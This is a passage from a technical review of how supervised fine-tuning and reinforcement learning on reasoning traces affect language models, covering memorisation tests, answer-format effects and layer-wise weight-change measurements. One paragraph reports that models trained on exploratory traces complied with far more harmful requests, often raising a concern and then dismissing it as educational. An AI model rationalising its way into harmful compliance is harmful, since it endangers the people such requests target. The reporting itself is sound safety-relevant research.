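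A model that already knows the answer does not need to search for it, so its solutions may go straight to the result. A student trained on them would then learn to leave out the false starts and checks that it needs on an unfamiliar question. Low divergence on the training questions does not prevent this. Experiments that removed the search from a teacher's solutions, described below, suggest that the harm could be considerable.

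### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, is a widely repeated claim. They tested it on synthetic tasks and did not train on long reasoning traces. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) in models trained on mathematics. They found that models trained with either method got worse at tasks that involve little reasoning, but that the loss was usually smaller with RL.

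A later study used the same 14-billion-parameter models to find out which skills change. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, built a test in which each question targets mainly one skill:

- calculation
- enumeration, or listing every case that fits a set of conditions
- simulation, or following a process step by step
- fact retrieval, such as recalling a theorem
- diagnosis, or finding and correcting an error planted in a solution

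The questions cover mathematics, science, programming and tasks that require little reasoning. Bai and colleagues also trained models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters using the same recipe.

SFT changed the five skills unevenly. On mathematics, the 4B model scored about three times as high as the original on diagnosis but below it on enumeration and simulation. The 14B model fell below the original on calculation, simulation and fact retrieval. Reinforcement learning changed the skills more evenly. Neither method transferred much to tasks without reasoning.

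The jump in diagnosis may partly reflect style. To score a point, a model had to answer correctly and explicitly identify a check of its own work. Bai and colleagues give phrases like "wait" and "let's recheck" as typical signs of such a check, and SFT on a teacher's long traces teaches a model to write them. An even profile also doesn't show that a model improved, since a model that training barely changed would have one too. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps in overall accuracy were sometimes modest.

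These comparisons can't show what a model's own text does under SFT, because the two methods differed in several ways at once.

| | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the solutions | Qwen3-32B | The model being trained |
| Use of wrong answers | Discarded | Lower their probability |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.000001 |
| Length of training | 1.5 passes over 47,000 problems | 140 steps |

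The learning rate for SFT was fifty times as high as for reinforcement learning, though the same rate can have different effects under the two methods. The reinforcement learning recipe had no penalty for moving away from the original model, so if it did protect old abilities, the cause was something else, possibly the on-policy text or smaller weight updates. Running SFT on the model's own solutions would help to distinguish between these explanations.

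Bai and colleagues argue that the training objective explains the difference, because the weights changed by nearly the same total amount under both methods. That evidence is doubtful, because two such different learning rates would be unlikely to produce totals within about 1% of each other. The table also lists 1.44 billion changed weights as 98% of the model, which can't be right for a model with 14 billion weights.

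The teacher's style also mattered. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, can write a long exploratory trace before its solution or skip it. SFT on solutions without the trace produced a profile dominated by calculation, while SFT on solutions with the trace produced a more even profile, including on physics questions outside the training domain. Both runs used the SFT objective, so the content of the text must account for much of the difference.

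### Losses that disappear with more training

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that some reported failures of SFT come from stopping training too early. They had Qwen3-32B solve 20,480 mathematics questions with long traces, kept one correct solution to each, and used these to train models without instruction training for eight passes, or 640 updates. The scores below are for Qwen3-14B-Base, in per cent, averaged over three runs.

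| Test | Original | Update 20 | Update 80 | Update 160 | Update 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 77.8 | 68.2 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 95.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 48.2 | 54.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 51.7 | 63.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 61.8 | 40.8 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 74.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 61.7 | 68.4 |

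Every score fell at first but ended higher than it began. These changes were far larger than the differences between the three runs. For GPQA-Diamond, the standard deviation across runs was below one point at both update 20 and update 640. A researcher who stopped after one pass, at update 80, would have reported a large gain in mathematics and a loss in instruction following.

The fall coincided with very long answers. At update 20, the model's average response on GPQA-Diamond had grown from about 1,000 tokens to 23,300. On MMLU-Pro, the average reached 27,300, close to the limit of 32,768, so many responses were probably cut off before giving an answer. In one geometry problem, a model at update 40 derived an equation it couldn't solve, wrote repeatedly that it was stuck, and hit the limit. The model seems to have learned to write long answers before it learned to use the extra length,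 and by update 640 its average response on GPQA-Diamond was down to 9,000 tokens.

The pattern also appeared with solutions from a different teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and with programming problems in place of mathematics. Not all scores recovered. Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, fell from 74.5% to 20.1% on MATH500 and then rose to 92.9%, but its instruction-following score fell from 55.2% to 42.3% and never returned to its starting level. InternLM2.5-20B rose from 20.9% to 41.4% on GPQA-Diamond but ended about four points lower on instruction following. Ren and colleagues note that *Through the Valley* (Luo and colleagues, 2025) had reported a related pattern in instruction-trained models, where a little long-trace data lowered accuracy in mathematics and more data restored it.

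Lowering the learning rate did not avoid the early losses. After one pass at a learning rate of 0.00005, Qwen3-14B-Base scored higher on programming and MMLU-Pro than before training. At a fifth of that rate, it scored lower on both than before training, and its instruction-following score fell to 40.5%, compared with 54.3% at the higher rate. The lower rate probably left the model nearer the bottom of the dip. A lower learning rate might therefore not have prevented the losses that Yuan and colleagues found, although the difference between their settings and those of Wu and colleagues had suggested that it could.

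Keeping the learning rate high did lower scores. Over sixteen passes with a gradually falling learning rate, most scores held steady or rose. When Ren and colleagues held the rate constant instead, some out-of-domain scores fell late in training. When they doubled the constant rate, scores fell broadly, including in mathematics.

Repeated training on a saved set of solutions does not seem to damage a model in itself. With 640 updates in each case, eight passes over about 2,500 solutions gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while a single pass over about 20,000 gave 46.8%. However, these solutions are long and difficult to learn, whereas a model may have little left to learn from its own short solutions after one pass.

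It is unclear how far this applies to self-training. If Qwen2.5-1.5B solved GSM8K's training questions about as often as its test questions, Yuan and colleagues would have had roughly 14,000 of its solutions. Three passes through those solutions, at 128 per update, would take about 330 updates. Qwen3-14B-Base had recovered on most tests well before that point. The same calculation for Llama2-7B gives only about 19 updates, so undertraining could explain some of its losses.

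However, long answers were central to the dip, and models that learn from their own short solutions don't have to adjust to longer ones. Qwen3-14B-Base showed no comparable fall when it trained on short solutions from the same teacher. More rounds also didn't help Mistral-7B, whose algebra score kept declining under SFT. An early dip is a weak explanation for a decline over four further rounds, though it is a good reason to distrust a single checkpoint.

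Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with the reinforcement learning method GRPO, using the same starting model, questions and number of updates. SFT reached 95.1% on MATH500 and 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond. The better of two GRPO runs reached 86.6% and 51.2%, also above the original model. The two methods did about equally well on following instructions. These results contradict a general rule that only reinforcement learning generalises, but they don't isolate the effect of the training objective, since SFT used solutions from a 32-billion-parameter teacher and GRPO used only the model's own. Ren and colleagues also note that they didn't match the two methods' total computing power.

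### What the solutions contain

The same starting model improved or got worse depending on which solutions it was trained on. Besides the long traces, Ren and colleagues tried three training sets of about the same size. One kept only the final step-by-step solution from each Qwen3-32B response, without the exploration before it. Another used human-written solutions to the same questions, which were often short and sometimes skipped steps. The last contained long traces for Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. These are the final scores of Qwen3-14B-Base, in per cent.

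| Training solutions | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Teacher, with exploration | 95.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Teacher, exploration removed | 82.4 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Human-written | 74.8 | 20.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Teacher, Countdown only | 91.5 | 43.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

Training on the human-written solutions caused the largest losses, lowering scores on all four tests. So SFT can cause broad losses without model-written text. This result doesn't exactly match the pattern of gains in the training domain and losses outside it, because the mathematics score fell too.

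Removing the exploration lowered scores most on hard problems. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition questions, the original model scored 14.7%. It scored 66.0% after training on solutions with the exploration and 17.0% after training on solutions without it. In self-distillation, a copy of the model that has seen the answer may write solutions like the shortened ones. Training on these would do little harm elsewhere but would also teach the model little about solving hard problems.

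Countdown involves almost no mathematical knowledge, yet training on it raised the AIME score to 41.7%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learns to try an approach, check it and backtrack, and that this procedure transfers. A model trained on its own solutions can learn the procedure only if it already uses it sometimes and the filter keeps those attempts. If its solutions are usually short and direct, self-training will mostly reinforce that. Ren and colleagues did not train any model on its own text, so it is unknown where self-generated solutions would fall in the table.

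Exploration also reduced safety, and more training didn't remove this effect. Ren and colleagues sent the models 300 harmful requests. Qwen3-14B-Base complied fully with 20.0% before training, 23.3% after training on the shortened solutions, and 53.7% after training on the full ones. Both training sets had the same questions and final solutions, so the difference comes from the exploratory text. Many responses raised a concern and then dismissed it, for instance by calling the request educational. Tests of mathematics, science and programming alone would not have shown this loss.

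### Smaller and larger models

The effect of training on the same solutions depends on model size. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the long traces, and the larger models gained more and recovered further. The smallest ended slightly below its starting point in mathematics and fell from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA-Diamond. Their table shows it rising from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro, although they describe its results as marginal or negative on every test. After 640 updates, its average response on GPQA-Diamond was still about 28,000 tokens long. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated the same check dozens of times until it reached the length limit.

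This model is close in size to the Qwen2.5-1.5B that Yuan and colleagues trained, and it had losses after training on a teacher's text. SFT on reasoning may harm small models no matter who writes the reasoning. The starting checkpoint matters too. Ren and colleagues trained the raw version of Qwen2.5-1.5B as well, and its MATH500 score rose from 3.9% to 38.0%. Before training, its responses on that test averaged 29,200 tokens, so much of the gain probably came from learning to finish an answer. The instruction-trained version that Yuan and colleagues used already had more ability that further training could damage.

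Parameter count is only a rough guide to how a model responds to training. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but scored much lower in mathematics before training, and training on Countdown raised its MATH500 score by less than one point. Yuan and colleagues found no consistent relation between size and overfitting in their own models.

Ren and colleagues tested no mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, and the largest model they trained was Google's Gemma3-27B. Its GPQA-Diamond score rose unevenly from 8.2% to 50.3%, but it started so low that it had little room to fall. For models larger than 27B parameters, the evidence on self-generated text is mainly the gains in PaLM-540B and Llama2-70B described earlier. Those gains make it unlikely that a model's own text is harmful at every scale, but they don't show whether another model's solutions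 to the same questions would have helped more.

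## Tests that separate memorising from other explanations

Yuan and colleagues say that their self-trained models memorised the training data. Apart from measurements of the models' weights, their evidence is that scores fell on other datasets. Scores can fall for at least four reasons:

- Memorising: the model has learned to reproduce particular training solutions and not a method that works on new questions.
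- Forgetting: training has overwritten abilities that the original model had.
- Answer style: the model can still work out the answer, but it writes it in a form that the marker doesn't accept, or never finishes.
- Losing variety: the model has kept one method and dropped others that some questions need.

Several of these could happen at once. In its pure form, each predicts a different set of results for the trained model.

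| Explanation | Training questions, reworded | Fresh questions of the same type | The failed test, rewritten in the training format | pass@k on the failed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | Worse than in the original wording | Much worse than the training questions | Still poor | Extra attempts help little, because they repeat the same steps |
| Forgetting | As good as in the original wording | Good | Still poor | Below the original model at every k |
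| Answer style | As good as in the original wording | Good | Most of the loss disappears | Low if the model always uses the wrong form, but rises quickly if it does so only sometimes |
| Losing variety | As good as in the original wording | Good at one attempt | Little change | pass@1 may hold up while the original model pulls ahead at larger k |

Besides rewording a problem, a test can edit it so that the right answer changes. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) points out that a model that relies on memory may fail on a paraphrase but keep its old answer when the meaning changes. For example, if Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, she sold 72 in total. Changing 48 to 50 makes the total 75, and a model that still answers 72 is probably recalling the original answer.

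A model can also memorise a method. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates simple edits to a problem, which leave the original solution steps valid, from hard edits, which don't. As an example of a hard edit, suppose Natalia sold one clip to each of 48 friends in April and one to each of half those same friends in May, and the question is how many different friends bought clips. The original method of halving and adding gives 72, but the answer is 48. A model that had narrowed to one method could fail here without having memorised any solution word for word.

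Existing results cover only part of the table. Wu and colleagues found that self-training raised scores on fresh GSM8K questions, which rules out the extreme case where the model only memorised its training data. Two of the four models that Yuan and colleagues trained got worse on GSM8K's test questions. That would fit memorising if their accuracy on the training questions had risen, but the paper doesn't report that accuracy.

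Yuan and colleagues measured pass@k only on GSM8K and MATH, the training datasets. In their MATH chart for Qwen2.5-1.5B, every score from one attempt to sixteen lies between about 33% and 38%. A question that a model solves in 10% of independent attempts has an 81% chance of being solved at least once in sixteen, so there can have been very few such questions. The attempts were probably almost identical, which makes this chart a poor test of whether the model's answers became less varied.

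### Changing a puzzle slightly

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measures memorising directly with Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". Ben must be lying, so he is a knave and Ann is a knight. If Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knave", he must be telling the truth, so he is a knight and Ann is a knave. The same method solves both puzzles, but an answer remembered from the first is wrong for both people in the second.

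A program can generate such puzzles, alter one statement and calculate the new answer. The memorisation score is the share of puzzles that a model solves in their original form but not after the change:

$$\text{score}=\text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{consistency})=\frac{\text{solved}-\text{solved both times}}{\text{total}}.$$

Consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles and 54 of those 90 after the change, its consistency is 0.6. Its score is its accuracy times the share of solved puzzles it then fails, or 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A model can get a low score either because it still solves most of those puzzles after the change or because it solved almost none to begin with.

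Random errors also raise the score. A model that has memorised nothing but gets a random 20% of puzzles wrong would solve 80 of 100, then 64 of those 80 after the change, for a score of 0.16. The score on training puzzles should therefore be compared with the score on unseen ones.

Xie and colleagues made that comparison after fine-tuning Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on up to 1,000 puzzles at a time. Memorisation scores were generally higher on the training puzzles, and reached about 0.5 on those with eight people. Changing the logic of a puzzle produced higher scores than changing its wording. A model may therefore have memorised its training questions even if it answers reworded versions well, so edits that change the answer are the stronger test.

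One edit, redefining knights as liars, measured something other than memorisation of the training puzzles. The models got almost every edited puzzle wrong, and Llama3-8B's memorisation score rose to about 0.8. The researchers suggest that the models associate knights with honesty, a habit learned from ordinary text rather than the training puzzles.

The models learned to reason even as they memorised. Training on puzzles with a given number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. As training went on, Llama3-8B's memorisation score rose, although it missed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were changed. This can happen because the score multiplies the share of puzzles solved by the share of those missed after a change. For example, a model that solves 30 of 100 puzzles and misses 70% of those after a change scores 0.21. If it later solves 90 and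 misses 50%, its score rises to 0.45, but the number of puzzles it solves both before and after the change also rises, from 9 to 45.

This weakens Yuan and colleagues' argument. Even if their models did memorise solutions, memorising may not have caused the losses on other datasets.

Xie and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on written solutions in which one step had been replaced by a step from another puzzle. Accuracy on unseen puzzles still improved, though less than with correct solutions. If word problems behave the same way, the faulty solutions that pass a self-training filter would slow learning but not reverse it.

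One failure looks more like a problem of answer style. After training on written solutions to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini sometimes failed on two-person puzzles because it kept listing assumptions and contradictions without reaching a conclusion. Judged by its score alone, the model would seem unable to solve the easiest puzzles in the set.

### Accuracy before the model starts copying

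Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) studied what a model can do before it memorises its training solutions, in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* By the end of fine-tuning, a model may reproduce every training solution exactly, so its accuracy on the training questions is weak evidence of what it has learned. Earlier in training, it may already reach the right answers in its own words, or get them wrong until it starts copying.

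They illustrate this with a problem about Natalia's clip sales. One sampled solution words the steps differently from the training solution and reaches the correct answer, 72. Another mistakenly doubles April's sales and reaches 144. A third copies the training solution word for word. Only the first solution suggests that the model can solve the problem without having memorised the text.

To detect copying, Kang and colleagues use perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a training solution $y$ of $n$ tokens to question $q$, it is

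$$\mathrm{Perp}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\log p_\theta(y\mid q)\right).$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the model gives the tokens a probability of one half on (geometric) average, and 1 means that it is certain of every token. The researchers treat a solution as memorised when its perplexity falls to a threshold $p$ or below. Accuracy before memorisation, after $m$ passes over the data, is

$$\min\left\{\max_{m'\le m}\Big(\mathrm{Acc}_{m'}\cdot\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{Perp}_{m'}>p]\Big),\ \mathrm{Acc}_m\right\}.$$

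This is the best accuracy the model has reached on a question while it was not yet copying, capped at its current accuracy. The table gives made-up figures for two questions, with a threshold of 1.5.

| After pass | Perplexity, both questions | Accuracy on question A | Accuracy on question B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 70% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy ends at 100% on both questions, but before memorisation it is 70% on A and 10% on B. The measure averages these two figures to predict 40% accuracy on test questions.

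In experiments with Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B on GSM8K and MATH, such predictions were close to the actual test scores. The measure explained between 88% and 97% of the variation in test accuracy across runs with different learning rates, numbers of training passes and amounts of data. Kang and colleagues chose the threshold that best fitted test accuracy, which makes the fit look better, but thresholds chosen using only one to three runs also worked for the remaining runs. Three older measures, including how far the weights had moved from their starting values, tracked the gap between training and test accuracy less well.

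The measure also identified fragile answers. The researchers gave trained models the original questions but began each solution with a neutral phrase such as "First" or "We know that". Accuracy was almost perfect without the phrase but fell substantially with it, mostly on questions with low accuracy before memorisation. It fell because the models had learned to continue one particular text.

### Applying the measures to self-trained models

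No study appears to have used either measure on a model that lost accuracy on other datasets after SFT on its own solutions, though one may exist. *Logic-RL* (2025) comes close because it uses the score from Xie and colleagues to compare SFT with reinforcement learning, in which a model does learn from its own output. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) adapts the neutral-phrase test to GSM8K's test questions. With the phrases added, a model that had memorised too heavily averaged 1.7 points below a normally trained one, which is too small a gap to account for losses of ten points or more.

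Accuracy before memorisation would have to be changed to work on self-training, because a model gives its own solutions high probability from the start. If it gives each token in a solution a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. This is below the threshold in the example, so the measure would count the solution as memorised before any training.

Filtering out questions with no correct samples can also make the measure predict too high a test score. Suppose a model solves half the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. With three samples per question, nearly all the easy questions stay in the training set but only 27% of the hard ones do. The model's average accuracy is then about 73% on the remaining questions, compared with 50% on all of them. The measure also depends on training and test questions coming from the same source, so even a corrected version would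 not predict scores on a different dataset.

The memorisation score is easier to apply to self-trained models. Researchers could change the numbers in GSM8K questions, recalculate the answers, and compare the self-trained model with the original on both training and test questions. The original model is an important baseline because it may have already memorised some of GSM8K during its earlier training.

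### Evidence that answer style is to blame

A model's answers can get much worse on other tasks after SFT even when no memorised solution is involved. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to estimate how likely a prompt change was to alter its answer. They then tested it on nine tasks about its own behaviour, including the one it was trained on. The figures are its average skill scores, where zero matches a simple guessing rule and one is perfect.

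| Training | Average skill |
|---|---|
| None | −0.007 |
| SFT | −0.069 |
| SFT with refreshed data | −0.105 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | −0.110 |
| Reinforcement learning with refreshed data | 0.039 |
| Reinforcement learning, all data | 0.037 |
| Reinforcement learning, several passes | 0.070 |

All three recipes that included SFT scored below the untrained model, and all three that used only reinforcement learning scored above it. When the researchers read the answers to the unfamiliar tasks, they found gibberish, which had been marked as zero. They conclude that SFT had tied the model so firmly to one output format that it could no longer produce the others.

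This is relevant to self-training, although the task isn't mathematics, because the training text included the model's own responses. In the version of SFT used, each example quoted the model's responses to the original and changed prompts inside a fixed template, then gave the probability. The model improved at predicting its full output, a task that resembles those quotations, and its largest losses were in recalling its confidence and proposing edits to a prompt.

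Refreshing the data meant replacing some of the quoted responses with ones from the current model. If stale text caused the harm, refreshing should have helped, but average skill was lower with refreshed data. The test was mild because each refresh covered only 1,000 of roughly 17,000 examples.

A fixed output form doesn't fully explain the losses. Plain SFT also lowered skill on the task it trained, and its largest loss was on recalling confidence, which requires a number between zero and one, as the training task does. The comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven because the reward included a bonus for answers in a readable format. In a related run, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on all the tasks. They attribute 55% of the improvement to more answers being readable and 45% to better answers.

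The Qwen3-8B results are better evidence that SFT can hide an ability without removing it. The model's average skill fell from 0.108 to −0.019 after SFT, then returned to 0.104 after reinforcement learning on the same single task. The reinforcement learning included none of the other eight tasks, so the model is unlikely to have relearned them from nothing. The form of the SFT examples also mattered. Among six versions, the one with only the final number left the model at −0.166, and one with a short stock explanation left it at 0.003.

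The same explanation fits Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model that Yuan and colleagues trained. Its oddly low starting scores on easy word problems suggest a fault in formatting or marking, and so do its later scores. After each round of training, the researchers averaged the trained weights with the original ones and trained the averaged model again.

| Test | Answer | Original | Trained | Averaged | Trained | Averaged | Trained | Averaged |
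|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Number | 7.3 | 35.8 | 5.9 | 21.6 | 1.3 | 40.1 | 9.8 |
| ASDiv | Number | 8.7 | 51.4 | 3.7 | 30.7 | 2.8 | 46.7 | 17.6 |
| MathQA | Option | 37.9 | 29.5 | 38.2 | 25.7 | 35.4 | 19.9 | 33.8 |

Each round of training raised the scores on questions with numerical answers and lowered the score on multiple choice, and each averaging step did the reverse. The model is unlikely to have repeatedly lost and regained the ability to do elementary arithmetic. The training solutions all ended in "The answer is" followed by a number or expression, so the model was probably switching between an answer format that suited word problems and one that suited multiple choice.

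The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B doesn't show this pattern. After the first round, its scores fell on both word problems and multiple choice, so a switch from options to numbers can't explain its losses on word problems. Some other change of form might, such as leaving out the closing phrase. Reading a sample of its wrong answers would be a quick way to find out, but Yuan and colleagues don't report doing this.

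### Forgetting or overfitting

Yuan and colleagues say that their models overfitted but forgot little, yet either overfitting or forgetting could lower scores on questions that the original model could already solve. They add that the bias in a model's own text may grow as the model generates new training data in each round. Losses that grow over the rounds wouldn't distinguish the two explanations either, because each round of training could also cause more forgetting.

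Evidence that the models had kept their earlier knowledge would help rule out forgetting. The closest test is MMLU-STEM, which requires knowledge of scientific facts. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost more than 13 points on it in the first round, which is evidence against the claim that the models forgot little, though the multiple-choice format may have caused part of the drop.

If a model has overfitted, its accuracy should hold or rise on the questions it trained on while falling on fresh ones from the same dataset. Qwen2.5-1.5B got worse on fresh GSM8K questions. Overfitting would be the better explanation if the model improved on the GSM8K questions it trained on, but if it got worse on those too, the cause would be general damage. Scoring the saved models on their training questions would be enough to show which happened.

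## Which layers change: the weight measurements

Yuan and colleagues also looked for memorisation in a self-trained model's weights. They estimated how much each layer matters for reasoning and measured how much training had changed it. The layers that mattered least had changed the most. The researchers argue that this mismatch explains why the model improved in its training domain and got worse elsewhere.

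These language models are stacks of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token from the layer before it, adjusts the numbers and passes them on. Early layers are close to the input text, and late layers to the output. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model named in most of the measurements, has 28 layers. Each layer has seven large weight matrices: four for attention, which carries information between tokens, and three in a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

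### Estimating how much a layer matters

Yuan and colleagues treat a weight as important if setting it to zero would greatly change the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text in a dataset. Testing more than a billion weights one at a time would take far too long, so they estimate the effect from the gradient, the slope of the loss as the weight changes.

For a single weight $w$, a Taylor expansion around its current value gives

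$$L(0)\approx L(w)-w\,L'(w)+\tfrac{1}{2}w^2L''(w).$$

Removing the weight therefore changes the loss by about $|w\,L'(w)-\tfrac{1}{2}w^2L''(w)|$. The second term is expensive to compute for a large model, and they leave it out. This leaves the absolute value of the weight times its gradient. The layer importance score adds up these values for all the weights in layer $n$:

$$I^n=\sum_{k,i,j}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial W^{k,n}_{i,j}}\,W^{k,n}_{i,j}\right|.$$

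Here $k$ picks out one of the layer's matrices, and $i$ and $j$ give the position of a weight within it.

Suppose a model has one weight and its loss is $(w-3)^2$. At $w=2$ the loss is 1 and the slope is −2, so the score is 2 × 2 = 4. Removing the weight would raise the loss from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The omitted term accounts for the other 4.

The estimate becomes less accurate as training succeeds. At $w=3$ the loss and its slope are both zero, so the score is zero, even though removing the weight would raise the loss from 0 to 9. A low score can therefore mean that the model would work as well without the weight, or that the weight already has the right value for this dataset.

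A layer's score also doesn't estimate the effect of removing the whole layer, because it sums the absolute weight-times-gradient values of the layer's weights. If one weight has a value of 4 and another has −4, they add 8 to the score, but the estimated effect of removing both is zero.

### Measuring how far a layer moved

The weight change for a layer compares its matrices before and after training:

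$$\Delta W^n=\sum_k\left\|W^{k,n}-W^{k,n}_{\text{SFT}}\right\|.$$

With the usual norm, the size of a difference is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If training changes two weights in a matrix by 0.03 and 0.04 and leaves the rest unchanged, the matrix has changed by 0.05. If another matrix in the layer has changed by 0.02 and the others haven't changed, the layer's weight change is the sum, 0.07.

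### What the measurements showed

The table gives the results, with approximate ranges read from the chart axes. Yuan and colleagues use BookCorpus, a collection of books, as text that needs no reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math is a version of the model with extensive further training in mathematics.

| Measurement | Model | Highest in | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance on MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | Early and late layers | 500 to 2,500 |
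| Importance on MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Early and late layers | 2,500 to 5,000 |
| Importance on MBPP (programming) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Early and late layers | 1,000 to 2,500 |
| Importance on BookCorpus | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | Middle layers | 140 to 240 |
| Change after self-training on MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Middle layers | 3.2 to 3.8 |
| Change after training on 7,500 human-written MATH solutions | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Middle layers | Up to about 4.0 |
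| Change after full mathematics training | Qwen2.5-1.5B to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | Early and late layers | 620 to 720 |

Yuan and colleagues call the early and late layers "reasoning-critical" and the middle ones "reasoning-trivial". These labels are relative, with no cutoff score between them. The researchers argue that a model learning to reason in general would change most in its critical layers, as the mathematics model did. Because the self-trained model changed most in the middle layers, they conclude that it was partly memorising its training data.

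The MATH scores show why the importance measure is hard to interpret. They are mostly lower in the mathematics model than in the original, although the mathematics model presumably relies on its layers for mathematics at least as much. This is consistent with the one-weight example, because after a lot of training on mathematics the loss is flatter and the scores shrink. The charts may also have used different numbers of examples, which would make their totals hard to compare.

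### Two proposed reasons for the mismatch

Yuan and colleagues first suggest that SFT in general changes early and late layers very little. They cite three studies of BERT and similar models. BERT is an older Google model that encodes text instead of generating it.

These studies support only half of the claim. The early layers did change little, but the late layers changed more than the layers before them. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, found that fine-tuning mainly affected the late layers, though training BERT to analyse sentence structure changed it from about the fifth of its 12 layers onward. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, also found larger changes in the later layers, and they attribute the same finding to Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay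 Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*.

Zhou and Srikumar add that even the late layers stayed fairly close to the original. They grouped words by label and measured the distances between the groups. The distances before and after training had a correlation above 0.5. Yuan and colleagues may mean this when they write that late layers preserve their original representations, but it doesn't imply that the middle layers change more.

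The BERT studies also measured each layer's output, not its weights. Each layer works on the output of the layer before it, so changes accumulate from layer to layer, and the last layers could show the largest output changes even if all the weights had changed equally. Merchant and colleagues also found that the outputs for sentences from outside the training domain stayed close to those of the original model, so in BERT, at least, fine-tuning had its largest effect on the kind of text used in training.

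The other suggested reason is that self-generated data suppresses changes in the early and late layers. Yuan and colleagues base this on a comparison with the model trained on 7,500 human-written solutions. Its early and late layers changed more than the self-trained model's, while the middle layers changed about as much in both. The difference in training time probably doesn't explain this. If the self-trained model solved about a quarter of its attempts, six attempts at each of MATH's 7,500 training questions would leave roughly 11,000 solutions. It would then have trained for more steps, which should have changed its weights more.

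The likely explanation is that a model's own text gives training less to correct. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is $p-1$. A token that the model already gives a probability of 0.8 therefore produces a gradient of size 0.2, while a token with a probability of 0.2 produces one of size 0.8. Human-written solutions contain more tokens that the model considers unlikely, so training on them changes the weights more.

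This effect alone would shrink the changes in every layer, so it doesn't explain why the middle layers moved equally far. Perhaps the early and late layers, which are closest to the words, have to adjust to human phrasing and notation. Their extra movement would then reflect a new writing style, not necessarily better reasoning. It is also unclear whether more movement in the critical layers helps, since Ren and colleagues found that training a different model on human-written solutions lowered its scores on all four tests reported earlier.

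### Problems with the argument

The contrast between the self-trained model and the mathematics model is the main evidence that good training changes early and late layers most. The mathematics model trained on 700 billion tokens. The self-trained model's roughly 11,000 solutions, at 300 tokens each and with three passes, would come to about 10 million tokens, one seventy-thousandth as many. The mathematics model's layers also moved nearly 200 times as far. Training on that scale resembles a language model's original training more than brief fine-tuning, and any of the differences between the two could have affected which layers changed most.

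The model trained on human-written solutions is a fairer comparison, because it had a similar amount of training. Its middle layers also changed most, so this pattern may be normal for brief SFT on mathematics, whoever wrote the text. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and attribute it to superficial learning from limited real data, but they report no test scores for the model trained on human-written solutions. They also assume that the mathematics model has strong general reasoning, without reporting out-of-domain scores for it.

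The peak in the middle is also small, and training changed every layer by a broadly similar amount in both models. Judging by the chart's axis, the most-changed layer in the self-trained model moved only about 19% further than the least-changed one. The difference looks larger on the chart because the axis starts at 3.2. The spread for the mathematics model is similar, about 16%.

Such an even pattern could come from the training algorithm. Yuan and colleagues don't name the one they used, but the usual choice is Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent typical size. A weight with small gradients then takes steps about as large as a weight with big ones, so how far a weight moves depends mostly on how consistently its gradients point the same way. After 100 equal steps, a weight ends up 100 steps from where it started if they all go in one direction, but only about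 10 if their directions are random.

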